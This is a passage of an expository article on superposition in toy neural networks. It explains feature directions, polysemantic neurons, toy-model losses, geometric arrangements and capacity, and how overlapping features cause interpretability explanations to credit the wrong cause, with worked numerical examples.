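# Superposition in toy models and the misattribution of behaviour to features

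## Features, neurons and what it means to explain a network by its parts

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a wheel in a photograph or French in a passage of text. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied the word to something they had found inside an image classifier. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) then trained small networks in which it clearly occurs.

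Both works belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Explanations in this field usually divide a network into parts and assign each a function. For example, one unit detects wheels, and another combines wheels and windows into cars. Superposition makes such explanations less reliable because features that share dimensions interfere with one another. This can lead to misattribution, where an explanation credits a behaviour to a feature, neuron or weight that did not produce it, or misses one that did.

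### Activations, weights and neurons

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer holds a list of m numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. A neuron is one entry in the list. To compute it, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

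Suppose a neuron for cars has a weight of 2 on an earlier neuron for wheels, a weight of −1 on one for fur, and no bias. A photograph that activates the wheel neuron at 0.8 and the fur neuron at 0.1 gives 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. One that activates them at 0.2 and 0.9 gives 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Once we know what the two earlier neurons represent, we can read the weights as a rule that wheels count for a car and fur counts against it.

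Explaining a network by its parts sometimes works well. Olah and colleagues found cases of this in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons detects cars, and its weights make it respond to windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. Other neurons detect curves at particular angles. The researchers set all the weights for these curve detectors by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

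### Features as directions

A feature does not need its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature i has a direction W_i, a fixed vector in the layer's activation space. When features 1 and 2 are present with values x_1 and x_2, they add x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 to the activations. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the activations with its direction, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A neuron is the special case of a direction with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere.

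The best-known example of linear representation comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The property a feature represents can be a very complicated function of the input, since only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. One reason to expect linear representation is that the next layer starts with weighted sums, so a neuron there can pick up a linearly represented feature in a single step. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that do not fit this pattern, in which days and months are laid out in circles, though researchers still dispute what those circles mean.

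A feature is harder to define than the geometry. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad because it would include mixtures such as cat-plus-car, while "any property humans understand" could exclude chemistry that a protein-folding network might use but nobody has described yet. They loosely settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, instead require that activity along the feature both predict a concept and causally affect the behaviour associated with it. Toy models, small networks trained on synthetic data, avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

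Whether it makes sense to ask what a single neuron means depends on the layer. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from other directions in the layer. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Word embeddings don't have one, because we could multiply all the embedding vectors by an invertible matrix and put its inverse into the weights that follow. The individual coordinates would change, but the network would behave the same way.

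### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even where the neuron axes are special, many neurons can't be given a simple label. Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether these share a subtle common factor, such as one linking headlights and eyes, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no shared shape. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

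Neurons in language models seem to be harder to explain with a short label. According to the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, but the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them. This shows that one short label is rarely enough, but it isn't a count of polysemantic neurons, because some of the rest may have no pattern at all.

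Superposition could explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, one layer has a neuron dedicated to cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that this saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. A layer can represent many features this way because, although a space of m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m.

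Polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things, as a two-feature example from Shi and colleagues shows. A layer has two neurons, and each feature has its own neuron, with W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives W_1 = (0.71, 0.71) and W_2 = (−0.71, 0.71). At value 1, feature 1 alone now sets both neurons to 0.71, and feature 2 alone sets them to −0.71 and 0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, and someone who saw only the second neuron could not tell which feature was present.

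The directions are still orthogonal, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. With feature 1 at 1 and feature 2 at 0.5, the layer holds (0.35, 1.06), and the dot products with W_1 and W_2 recover the two feature values, up to rounding. Rotation preserves the dot products between feature directions for any number of features. If W is the matrix with the feature directions as columns, then WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair, and for any rotation O, (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW.

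The rotation leaves the readouts unchanged only because no ReLU acts on these two neurons. If one did, activating feature 2 alone would produce activations of (0, 0.71), and the readouts for the two features would both be 0.5. This is why training with a ReLU somewhat favours aligning features with neurons.

Superposition starts when a third feature has to fit into the same plane. If its direction is W_3 = (0, 1), between the two turned directions, then feature 3 alone, at value 1, produces a reading of 0.71 on both feature 1 and feature 2, although neither is present. This effect of one feature on the readout of another is called interference. Rotation cannot remove it, because a plane cannot contain three directions that are all at right angles to each other.

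Superposition in this sense requires more than overlap between two directions. Two directions 45 degrees apart in a plane overlap, but a different pair of readout vectors would still recover both features exactly. With three features in two dimensions, no linear readout can do that for every combination of values. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder (any procedure that turns activations back into feature values) recover each feature to within a stated error. Without this requirement, one could choose a thousand overlapping directions in a plane and claim that it stores a thousand features.

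A layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, meaning neurons that serve several features. But polysemantic neurons can also appear without superposition, through rotation and other causes. Finding them does not by itself confirm superposition, so Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Four operations behind an explanation

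A feature-level explanation describes a network's behaviour in terms of named features and the connections between them. Researchers build these explanations using four operations: reading a unit's activation, attributing an output to units, ablating or steering a unit, and reading weights. For example, a researcher who has seen neuron 4e:55 respond mostly to cats might label it a "cat detector". The four operations support different claims and fail in different ways.

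Reading an activation means running inputs through the network and noting when the unit is active, often by collecting the inputs that activate it most. The researcher then claims that the property is present when the unit is active. Misattribution here means misreading what the unit responds to, as when a neuron fires at a car and the researcher records a cat. Lists of top examples offer limited protection against this error. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that found coherent-looking patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

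Attribution divides an output among the units that fed into it. For a single weighted sum, this division is exact. If the neuron has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 on the score for "sports car", it contributed 1.5 to that score. This figure applies to one output on one input. It can be correct even if the explanation is wrong, because it measures the neuron's contribution, and crediting that contribution to cats relies on the neuron's label. If there are nonlinear steps between the unit and the output, the division also depends on the attribution method. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

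Ablation removes a unit, usually by setting its activation to zero. Steering forces the unit on, or adds a feature direction to the activations. Researchers then measure what changes, which supports a causal claim that the behaviour depends on the unit. If ablating the "cat detector" damages the recognition of cars, a researcher who trusts the label will wrongly conclude that the network uses a cat feature to recognise cars. Ablation can also make a unit that matters seem unimportant, because other parts of the network compensate for its removal.

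A unit's activity often suggests a different role from the one causal tests show. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found single neurons in language models that responded to French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore indicate French well but contribute almost nothing to how the model processes it.

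Reading weights supports the broadest claim, because weights stay the same for every input. A strong positive weight between two labelled units suggests a general rule, such as "wheels suggest cars". But if the "cat detector" also responds to cars, training could strengthen its weight to a road-scene unit because of the cars, and the label would lead a reader to interpret that weight as "cats suggest roads". Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately.

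Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. Near the bottom, a decoder can read the feature's value from the activations. Higher up, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the explanation names. At the top, the explanation correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. Evidence for a lower level does not carry over to a higher one.

### Three senses of independence

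Much of the trouble with the "cat detector" comes from giving a polysemantic neuron a single label. The natural fix is to describe the network by its feature directions instead of its neurons. Tools such as sparse autoencoders try to estimate these directions from activations. This helps only if we can understand the features one at a time. People often express this condition by calling the features independent, but the word covers three properties that can occur separately.

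Two features are statistically independent if the presence of one in the data doesn't change the probability of the other. Fur and ears are not independent, since animals tend to have both. Orthogonality is instead a property of the network's geometry. Two features are orthogonal if their directions have a dot product of zero, so neither feature affects the other's readout.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of features that always occurred together, and the networks tended to place them at right angles, where they don't interfere with each other. This makes sense because features that always occur together have the most opportunity to interfere. Pairs that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions along one line.

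Elhage and colleagues call activations decomposable if they break down into features whose meaning is "not dependent on the value of other features". They illustrate this with sixteen images of four shapes, each in four colours. A network could use one neuron per image. It could instead decompose the images, using four neurons for colour and four for shape, so that the "red" neuron stands for red whether the shape is a triangle or a square. It could also represent all sixteen images with a binary code on four on-off neurons. This code represents more items than there are neurons, which corresponds to superposition.

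"Toy Models of Superposition" lists four properties of representations, each stricter than the last: decomposability, linearity, the absence of superposition, and alignment of features with neurons. It calls decomposability "ultimately the most important" because it reduces how much a person has to examine. A hundred on-off features can combine in 2^100 ways, about 10^30, which is far too many to check. If each feature keeps its meaning whatever the others are doing, a hundred descriptions cover every combination, much as a programmer can understand a program's memory variable by variable. But if a feature's meaning depends on which other features are on, it can't be described on its own, and we have to examine combinations again.

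On this list, a decomposable representation may or may not have superposition. Overlap makes features harder to read but doesn't change what any of them means. However, Elhage and colleagues only hypothesize that decomposability is widespread. Their toy models can't settle the question, because the features in them are input variables whose meanings the experimenter fixed in advance. In a trained network, a feature's effect on later layers might depend on which overlapping features accompany it. If so, separating the directions would not be enough to understand each feature on its own.

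## How a small network stores more features than it has dimensions

The basic toy network of Elhage and colleagues compresses n feature values into a layer of m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, then estimates the original values from that layer. Because we know the features, we can see which ones the layer keeps, which direction represents each, and how much they interfere with one another.

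### The data, the network and the loss

Elhage and colleagues think of the input x as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. Each feature value x_i is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore active (nonzero) with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other features in the basic setup. High sparsity imitates real data, where most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King.

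The network first computes h = Wx. The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, so each active feature adds x_iW_i to h. The network then computes its estimate of the input, x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, and b holds one bias per feature. Together, the two steps give this estimate of a single feature:

x'_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

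Here ‖W_i‖² is the squared length of the direction W_i. The feature's own value comes through at full strength if this is 1, and the network has dropped the feature if it is 0. The sum over j is the interference from the other features.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The loss sums the squared errors over all inputs and features, weighting the error on feature i by its importance I_i. The experimenter also sets I_i, which represents how much the feature matters to the task. For example, floppy ears matter a great deal to a network that tells dog breeds apart. The loss doesn't directly reward or penalise overlap, so superposition will appear only where it reduces the reconstruction error.

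### Why a linear network keeps only m features

Suppose we remove the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis of linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like this:

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the first term of the loss feature benefit. This term shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second term is interference, which grows when two feature directions are not at right angles. Because the dot products are squared, negative overlap adds as much interference as positive overlap of the same size.

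With three equally important features in a plane, keeping two at right angles and dropping the third gives a loss of 1, all from the missing feature. Keeping all three as unit directions 120 degrees apart, in a triangle, makes the first term 0. But each pair of directions then has a dot product of −1/2, so the six ordered pairs contribute 1/4 each, for a loss of 1.5. Shortening the directions until ‖W_i‖² = 2/3 lowers the loss to 1, with 1/3 from the first term and 2/3 from the second. The best triangle therefore only ties with dropping a feature.

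A linear network that passes its input through m dimensions can remove at most m features' worth of error. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove this in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* for equally important features that average zero. Because the network has only m dimensions, the matrix WᵀW has at most m nonzero eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue λ reduces the error by 2λ − λ², in units of one feature's mean squared value, which is never more than 1. The network can reach the limit by keeping m features at right angles. When importances differ, the best choice is to keep the m most important features, much as principal component analysis compresses data by keeping the directions with the most variation.

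### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU back in place, it helps to group inputs by how many features are active. Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

L = S^n L_0 + (1 − S) S^(n−1) L_1 + … + (1 − S)^n L_n

where L_k collects the losses on inputs with exactly k active features. As S approaches 1, the first two terms dominate. With 20 features and S = 0.95, about 26% of inputs have two or more active features. At S = 0.99, fewer than 2% do.

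L_0 covers the case where no feature is active. Then h is zero and the estimate of feature i is ReLU(b_i), which should be zero, so L_0 only penalises positive biases.

For L_1, suppose that only feature i is active. The layer then holds x_iW_i. The network should output x_i for feature i and zero for every other feature j, but what it outputs is ReLU(‖W_i‖²x_i + b_i) and ReLU((W_j · W_i)x_i + b_j). Setting x_i = 1 and adding up the squared errors gives

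Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

This has the same two parts as the linear loss, but the interference now passes through a ReLU. If W_j · W_i is negative and the bias is zero, the false reading on feature j is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active. The triangle of unit directions, which had a linear loss of 1.5, now recovers any single active feature exactly, whatever its value. Positive interference still causes errors, which is why the trained networks tend not to have it when it can be avoided.

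A negative bias can remove small positive interference. Suppose two unit directions have a dot product of 0.1. When feature 1 is fully active, feature 2 gets a false reading of 0.1, which a bias of −0.1 cancels. The bias also reduces feature 1's correct reading from 1 to 0.9. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that rescaling can undo this reduction. Multiplying the feature directions by √α and the biases by α multiplies every output by α, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output equally. With α = 1/0.9, the correct reading returns to 1 and the false one stays at zero.

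That repair is complete for on-off features but leaves some error in features with graded values. A true value of 0.5 comes out as about 0.44, and anything below 0.1 comes out as zero. A negative bias therefore lets the network use more directions but distorts weak signals.

Errors also return when several features are active at once. If all three features of the triangle are active at the same value, their directions cancel and h is zero, as if nothing were active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem by using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the same point as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no decoder can reliably recover the original colour from that point alone. If at most two of the three features can be active, each point corresponds to only one colour.

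The number of features that can be active at once before recovery fails depends on whether recovery must work for almost every input or for all of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied on-off features with well-spread directions. They proved that, for random inputs, a ReLU network with a suitable bias correctly identifies which features are on with high probability, while the average number of active features is up to the order of m/log n. To guarantee this for every input, they had to limit the number of active features to the order of √m and arrange the directions so that all pairs overlap equally. This gap is expected because the worst case includes rare combinations in which many small interferences add up.

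### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off appears in the smallest case, a layer with one dimension and two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of using this layer. The first sets W = [1, −1], which stores the features as an antipodal pair, on the same line but with opposite signs. The layer holds h = x_1 − x_2, and the network estimates feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). The second sets W = [1, 0], which keeps feature 1 exactly but always outputs zero for feature 2.

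| Input (x_1, x_2) | Probability | h for the pair | Output of the pair | Squared error of the pair | Squared error when keeping only feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

Storing both features fails only when both are on, and then it misses both. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the average total error is 2p². Keeping only one feature fails whenever the other is on, which gives an average error of p. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 for storing both and 0.05 for keeping one. Storing both has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2.

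This comparison slightly favours the pair because a dropped feature is read as zero. As Shi and colleagues note, guessing the feature's average value is better, and the bias in the toy network can supply that value. The error when only one feature is kept then falls to p(1 − p), or 0.0475 at p = 0.05, and storing the pair gives a lower error only when p is below 1/3. The difference hardly matters for sparse features.

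The features in the trained networks have graded values, which increases the pair's advantage. When both features are active, the output for the larger one is its value minus the smaller one's, and the output for the smaller one is zero. Averaged over values between 0 and 1, the total error is p²/3, compared with p/3 for keeping one feature and reading the other as zero. At p = 0.05, the pair's error is one twentieth of the alternative's instead of one tenth.

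The nonlinear readout is essential to this result. A common measure of recovery is R², the share of a feature's variation that a readout explains. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a readout no better than always guessing the average. For the on-off pair with the ReLU, each feature has a mean squared error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is 0.947 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

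A linear readout can't get past R² = 1/2, however sparse the features are. Half the variation in h comes from feature 1 and half from feature 2, and a linear rule can't separate them. Whenever feature 2 turns on, h falls by 1, and the estimate of feature 1 falls too. Sparsity makes this error rarer, but it reduces the variation in feature 1 by the same proportion. Researchers often test for a feature by training a linear readout, called a linear probe, on a layer's activations. In this example, a probe would get a mediocre score on a feature that the network itself recovers almost perfectly.

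### What trained networks do

The calculations so far compare arrangements chosen by hand. To see which arrangements training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network kept the five most important features, and so did the ReLU network when every feature was always active. The ReLU network gave each of those five its own dimension and set the bias for each of the other fifteen to that feature's average value.

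As sparsity increased, the ReLU network represented more features. The less important ones entered superposition first, mostly as antipodal pairs, while the most important still had their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature shared dimensions with others. Positive interference and negative biases also appeared then, as we would expect once purely negative overlap is no longer possible. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same way.

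The sequence is easy to picture in an even smaller example, with five features in two dimensions. When the features are dense, the network stores two at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two antipodal pairs. At 90% it stores all five, in directions that form a pentagon. Several outside researchers, including groups at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, reproduced the basic results and reported this in comments published with Elhage and colleagues' paper.

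To isolate what happens to a single feature, Elhage and colleagues returned to networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting map has three main regions, in which the network doesn't store the second feature, uses the whole dimension for it, or stores both features as an antipodal pair. The boundaries looked sharp, and they describe crossing one as a phase change, by analogy with melting or boiling.

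Adding importance to the on-off example shows where such boundaries come from. If we read a dropped feature as zero, the loss is I_2p for ignoring feature 2, p for ignoring feature 1, and (1 + I_2)p² for storing both as an antipodal pair. At p = 0.05, the pair has the lowest loss for any I_2 between about 0.05 and 19. At p = 0.3, that range shrinks to between about 0.43 and 2.3, and above p = 0.5 the pair never has the lowest loss. Each loss changes smoothly, but the best arrangement changes abruptly where the two lowest losses cross. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the same kind of crossing in their theoretical version of the map, which compares the losses of these three arrangements.

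In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension without a bias. In part of the map, the best weights change smoothly from one arrangement to another, which explains a blurry area in the trained results. He also found a fourth arrangement, in which both weights are close to 0.71 with the same sign, so the network outputs roughly the average of the two features for both. This happens when both features are important and usually active, which makes their average a reasonable guess for each. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the map looks quite different with other activation functions. The finding that distinct regimes exist therefore seems more reliable than the exact location of their borders.

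### Pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra

With more features, the arrangements become regular. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. A represented feature has a squared length close to 1 and a dropped one close to 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

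In "Toy Models of Superposition", the number of dimensions per feature levelled off at 1 and again at 1/2 as sparsity increased, though the researchers had expected it to fall smoothly. At 1/2, the network represents about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs, and it keeps this arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

To look at features one at a time, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

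D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features, taken together, use its direction. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. In the triangle, each unit direction has a dot product of −1/2 with the other two, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

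When they plotted the dimensionality of every feature, the values clustered at a few fractions, each matching a particular shape.

| Shape formed by the directions | Features | Dimensions used | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

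In each row, the dimensionality is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features sharing them. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of finding how electric charges that repel each other will settle on the surface of a sphere. The resemblance comes from the one-active-feature loss. If the represented features all have length 1 and the biases are zero, the first term of that loss is constant, and the rest penalizes directions that point too much the same way. Reducing the loss therefore means spreading points out on a sphere.

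A network with 30 dimensions divides the space into small blocks at right angles to one another, rather than forming one large 30-dimensional shape. One block may hold a pair of features, and another may hold three arranged in a triangle. Features in different blocks don't interfere, which limits how many can interfere with any given feature and makes it less likely that several do so at once.

Elhage and colleagues warned that this geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and may partly reflect their particular toy model, but it survives some variation in how often features are active. They started with five features in two dimensions, which form a pentagon when each is active 5% of the time, then varied the frequency of one. Making it more common pushed the other four directions away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the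 pentagon gave way to two antipodal pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. The shapes also change when features tend to occur together.

### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the fraction of a dimension given to each feature as a resource that training divides up. They call it capacity and define it as

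C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

A feature's capacity is the dimensionality defined by Elhage and colleagues, with the numerator and denominator both multiplied by ‖W_i‖². Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities can't add up to more than m, the number of dimensions. Thirty antipodal pairs reach this limit exactly when m = 30, because each of the 60 features has a capacity of 1/2 and 60 × 1/2 = 30.

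When total capacity is fixed, the best allocation is one where a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has a fractional share. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets no capacity if even its first bit would reduce the loss by less than this common amount, and it gets a whole dimension if its last bit still reduces the loss by more. This explains why networks can ignore some features, give others a whole dimension, and make the rest share.

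Scherlis and colleagues worked out how capacity is divided among features in a simpler network, which squares its activations and predicts a weighted sum of the squared features. Whether features share dimensions depends on the kurtosis of their values, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, each increment of capacity given to a feature reduces the loss by at least as much as the one before, so a feature gets either a full dimension or none. Above 3, each increment reduces the loss by less than the one before, so sharing dimensions can give a lower loss.

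Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and then takes a uniformly random value, positive or negative, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, the kurtosis is 36, and features share dimensions over a range of importance whose top is 17.5 times its bottom.

The two models divide capacity among features differently. In the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues, a feature's capacity stays close to 1/2 over a large range of settings, as we would expect from antipodal pairs. In the squaring network, capacity changes smoothly from 0 to 1, and all the features that share dimensions belong to one large block.

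With antipodal pairs, we can rotate the layer so that each neuron carries only two features, but in one large block every neuron mixes many features however we rotate the layer. We therefore can't tell how badly a layer's neurons mix features just from knowing that it has superposition.

The ReLU network studied so far applies no nonlinearity to the layer h, so nothing favours aligning its features with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on that layer, using ten features and five neurons. When features were fairly dense, neurons tended to represent one feature each. As sparsity rose, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks had neurons of both kinds.

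### Larger networks

Superposition does not require neat shapes. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same ReLU network on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active on each input. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the layer grew wider, the first group expanded until it included every feature. At every width they tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

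A network can represent some features and drop other, identical ones because each additional direction adds interference for the others. A dropped feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, whatever the layer's width. The loss from a represented feature depends on the interference it receives, which grows with the number of active represented features and shrinks as the layer gets wider. In a narrow layer, dropping some features keeps the rest readable.

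Guo and colleagues modelled the represented directions as random, with no pairs or polygons, and this predicted the results of training well. In their theory, the width needed to fit every feature is proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features with an average of 50 active, this is about 265 dimensions, multiplied by a constant of order one. The same formula appears in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

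The error follows the pattern of the two-feature example. When most features are dropped, it grows in proportion to E, just as the error of a dropped feature was p. When all the features fit, it grows roughly in proportion to E², just as the pair's error was 2p², and it halves each time the width doubles. The fraction of represented features rises continuously with width, whereas Elhage and colleagues saw individual features switch abruptly between dropped and represented. The fraction can rise gradually even if each feature is either clearly represented or clearly dropped.

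These results rely on simulations and approximations, but Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved a related advantage. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and removed the bias. A layer of m dimensions can still remove only about m features' worth of error without overlap, but it can remove about m³ features' worth with overlap and a cubic readout. The larger figure holds up to a constant factor if there are more than m³ features and each is active with a probability of about 1/m³ or less. For ten dimensions, that means on the order of a thousand features instead of ten. The proof doesn't cover the ReLU, but it shows that the benefit of superposition isn't just a product of how the toy networks were trained.

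### Overlap from too little training

Feature directions can also overlap because training stopped too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reproduced the toy experiments and included a control with 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions. Since every feature can have its own dimension, a fully trained network should show no superposition. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% at 0.99.

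Bal then trained the same networks for 8,000 steps. The apparent superposition vanished, every feature had its own dimension, and the loss was close to zero. At a sparsity of 0.99, each feature is active on only one input in a hundred, so few training inputs provide a signal for adjusting its direction. The conditions that favour superposition also slow training, so overlapping directions at a single point in training could reflect either superposition or incomplete training. In a toy model, we can train for longer and check whether the overlap remains.

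## How overlapping features lead an explanation to credit the wrong cause

To explain a layer's activations, we infer which features produced them. When features overlap, this inference can be wrong even if we know every feature direction exactly. We can show how with five features in a plane, where we can calculate every output by hand and compare it with the features that were actually present.

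### What a readout picks up

Suppose a layer holds h, the sum of x_jW_j over the active features. To read feature i, we take the dot product of h with a readout direction V_i. Shi and colleagues split the result into two main parts:

V_i · h = (V_i · W_i) x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (V_i · W_j) x_j

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum, called cross-talk, is the interference from the other active features. A trained network also has a residual, which comes from anything in the layer that the listed features don't describe. The toy networks use W_i itself as the readout direction, so the overlaps are the dot products between feature directions.

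In the next example, five features have unit directions spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the circle. Neighbours have a dot product of 0.309, and non-neighbours have one of −0.809. The network adds a bias of −0.309 to each readout and then applies a ReLU. The bias is just large enough to cancel the cross-talk that one fully active feature causes in its neighbours.

When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the raw readouts for features 1 to 5 are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The bias and ReLU then set every output to zero except feature 1's, which becomes 0.691. For this input, an explanation based on the outputs is right about which feature is active.

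These numbers illustrate the geometry, and a trained network would rescale them, as the trained pentagons of Elhage and colleagues show. To make up for a negative bias here, the network would multiply every output by 1.447, which would bring feature 1 back to 1 without changing which outputs are zero.

A better arrangement would not remove the overlap either. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of n(n − m)/m for the sum of squared dot products between n unit directions in m dimensions, counting each pair in both orders. For five directions in a plane the limit is 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it.

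### Two present features that look like a third

Suppose only features 1 and 3 are active, each at value 1. The raw readouts for features 1 to 5 are 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5 and −0.5. Features 1 and 3 each reduce the other's readout by 0.809, and each adds 0.309 to the readout of feature 2, which lies between them. After the bias and the ReLU, the outputs for features 1 and 3 are zero, and the only nonzero output is 0.309 for feature 2, which was absent from the input.

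This input produces two kinds of misattribution. Feature 2 is a case of false presence, because the readout shows it but the input doesn't contain it. Features 1 and 3 are cases of missed presence. False presence depends on positive overlap, so *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind: the more positive the dot product between two directions, the more likely a spurious activation is to corrupt a reconstruction.

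W_1 + W_3 is exactly 0.618W_2, so the layer holds the same two numbers as it would if feature 2 were present alone at 0.618, and a more careful readout wouldn't help. Suppose feature 1 were wheels, feature 2 snow and feature 3 fur. A photograph of a dog in a car would then put the layer in the same state as a faintly snowy scene, and everything computed from the layer would be the same for both. It would be fair to say that the snow feature was active in the layer, but wrong to say that snow in the photograph caused the behaviour, because the cause was the wheels and fur.

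### Ablation and steering can confirm the mistake

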